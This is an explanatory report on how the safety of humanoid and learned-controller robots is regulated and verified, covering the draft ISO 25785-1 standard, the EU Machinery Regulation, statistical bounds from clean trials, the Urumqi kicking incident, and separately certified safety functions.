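ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO's project page lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that consultation on the draft has begun, so manufacturers can't yet certify a robot against a finished text. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the project started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in 2028. DIN's *Robotics* lists a project for a European version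 that began in January 2026.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it doesn't cover homes. A separate second part will cover integrating the robot into an application.

Companies are not waiting for standards before introducing humanoids designed to work close to people. In September, Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported on one such model. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and considers the standards far from ready. China's industry ministry is responding to this gap with a draft guideline that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including standards for testing and safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for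 humanoid robots* (2026).

### What EU law requires of learned safety functions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A person detector that triggers a brake fits this definition, but a network that plans how to pick up a bottle fits it only if the developer also relies on it to keep the arm away from people.

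The distinction determines who must assess the system. Part A of the regulation's first annex lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", along with machines with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an independent body must assess everything in Part A. For machines with built-in systems, this obligation covers only the learned safety function.

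The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance firm, argues that it does, because training is a form of evolution whose results appear during operation. This interpretation has no official status, but a developer who ignores it takes a legal risk.

Other duties apply even if the learned part has no safety function. The manufacturer must assess the risks of the machine's intended use and of any misuse that it could reasonably foresee. It must remove hazards through design where possible, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the risks that remain. For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation adds requirements for the control system:

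- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to keep for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The limit on movement space is hard to meet with a generator alone, because nothing guarantees that its samples will stay within that limit. A fixed limit in the robot's controller is much easier to verify.

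The regulation also requires an emergency stop to act quickly "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could kneel before it switches off. A loss of power must not create a hazard, so it would be hard to justify a robot that collapses on somebody when its battery fails. Machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt, but a skill developed on such a machine would have to meet these requirements once it runs on a commercial robot.

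In July 2026 the EU changed the law so that most of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, no longer applies directly to machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write the act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) objects that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. However, the EU also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to the same date, so keeping machinery under that act would not have brought those rules into force sooner. The requirement for independent assessment of learned safety functions still starts in January 2027.

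### What a run of clean trials proves

Developers often support a safety claim with a series of trials in which nothing went wrong. Suppose each trial has an unknown probability p of a harmful collision. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean series would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

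| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30 minutes |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 4 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 500 hours |

So the strongest claim that 250 clean trials support is a failure rate below 1.2 per cent. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, at about 3.7/n, which gives the figure of 7 per cent for Long and colleagues' fifty clean runs. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

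Even one harmful collision in 10,000 movements is a modest goal. A robot that makes one movement a minute for 2,000 working hours a year makes 120,000 movements, so it would still have about 12 harmful collisions a year. Without its checker, the Baxter network would succeed 98.4 per cent of the time, which is a failure rate 160 times as high.

Safety hardware has to meet a much stricter target. Performance level d, a common grade for robot safety functions, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this through trials alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years of continuous operation for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components, and use duplicate circuits and automatic self-tests to reduce it. They can't do this calculation for a learned generator, because a neural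 network has no components whose failure rates would predict how often it chooses a bad movement.

### When the scene or the model changes

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the robot will meet in use. Suppose a developer runs 25 trials in each of ten rooms, and the room's layout determines whether the robot hits something. The 250 trials then provide only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1.2 to 26 per cent. This can happen with learned generators, as GenGenIK's failures clustered in particular scenes.

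Rare conditions cause a similar problem. A robot might fail half the time when a child is nearby and never otherwise. If a child is present in one trial in a hundred, the overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent, and the robot has a 29 per cent chance of completing 250 trials without a failure. The bound of 1.2 per cent would be correct for that mixture of scenes, but in a nursery the robot would fail in half of its trials.

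Retraining also weakens the evidence, because changing a network's weights can alter its output anywhere, including in scenes where the old version was reliable. The old network's clean trials bound the new network's failure rate only if the developer can show that the two behave alike. Repeating the old test scenes with the new network will detect some problems, but a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs another 30,000 clean trials. Under the Machinery Regulation, a software change after sale also counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain additional protection.

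Public demonstrations provide even weaker evidence than a planned series of trials. Koetsier points out that a polished demo shows a robot under ideal conditions and doesn't show how it handles rare or ambiguous ones. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who wants companies to show how they learn from failures in use and estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to collect such data. iMerit sells data services for training AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but demos are weak evidence of performance in rare conditions whether or not Cass is right.

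### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi, China. A video shows the kick. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which weighs more than 30 kg, and says it was performing a programmed routine inspired by kung fu. According to the organisers, the boy had no serious injuries and didn't need hospital treatment.

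The cause is not established. Kowal supposes that the robot was carrying out its routine and the boy happened to be in its way, which is plausible, but he cites no investigation. He doesn't report whether the robot could detect people, whether that function was switched on, or whether an operator could have stopped the robot in time. It is also unclear whether a learned controller produced the kick, so the incident is not evidence that learned movements are more dangerous than conventionally programmed ones.

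If Kowal is right, the robot may have performed the kick as intended. In that case, a better motion generator would have made no difference, because the kick would have been valid if nobody had been nearby. A barrier would have helped whatever the cause, if it kept the audience farther away than the robot could reach by stepping, kicking or falling. ISO 25785-1, as drafted, would not cover an event like this because the public was present.

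### Certifying a simple safety function separately

Because trial evidence is weak, there is a strong case for keeping people's protection separate from the learned generator. A brake that acts on measured distance and speed can be simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, and its protection doesn't depend on which movement the network proposes. The developer can then retrain the network without proving the brake's reliability again, as long as the new version stays within the speed and load limits used in the original calculation. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), the chief executive of the Italian humanoid company distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. The company is taking this approach by combining AI with independent safety-critical control.

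Critics reply that a simple safeguard can make the robot nearly useless. A robot that must stay 1.08 m from people can't hand someone a cup. Thumm and colleagues' simulated arm made little progress when it stopped for anyone nearby. People may also try to disable a safeguard that constantly interrupts their work. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by someone at a company that sells to the industry, argues that robots should slow down, reroute or pause depending on the situation rather than always make an emergency stop.

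This objection applies mainly to crude distance rules. In simulation, the arm covered most of its path once the safety function could slow it and allow low-energy contact. Rerouting is harder to separate from the generator, because a safety function that reroutes the arm has to plan movements as well as limit them.

A more serious objection is that a simple function can miss hazards. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift with an AI system that brakes automatically when it detects an imminent collision. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise them as a person, and the brake never engages. Even a reliable brake depends on the learned detector, which is much harder to verify. A laser scanner needs no learned detector because it reacts to any object that enters its field, but it can't detect someone behind the boxes either, and it would also stop the forklift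 for a stray piece of packaging.

Some dangers don't involve the robot getting too close to anybody. A separation monitor would not prevent a robot from spilling boiling water at a safe distance, or from putting the wrong chemical in a container that somebody opens later. Koetsier adds that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has gone wrong earlier in its decision-making. Developers therefore still need to test the learned skill for hazards that the safety function doesn't cover, and those tests have all the limits of trial evidence.

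Separating the learned network from the safety functions works best for an arm bolted to the floor, which can brake without the network. A humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, so the safety case must cover its balance controller. If that controller is learned and the manufacturer relies on it for a safe stop, the EU's requirement for independent assessment may well apply to it too.
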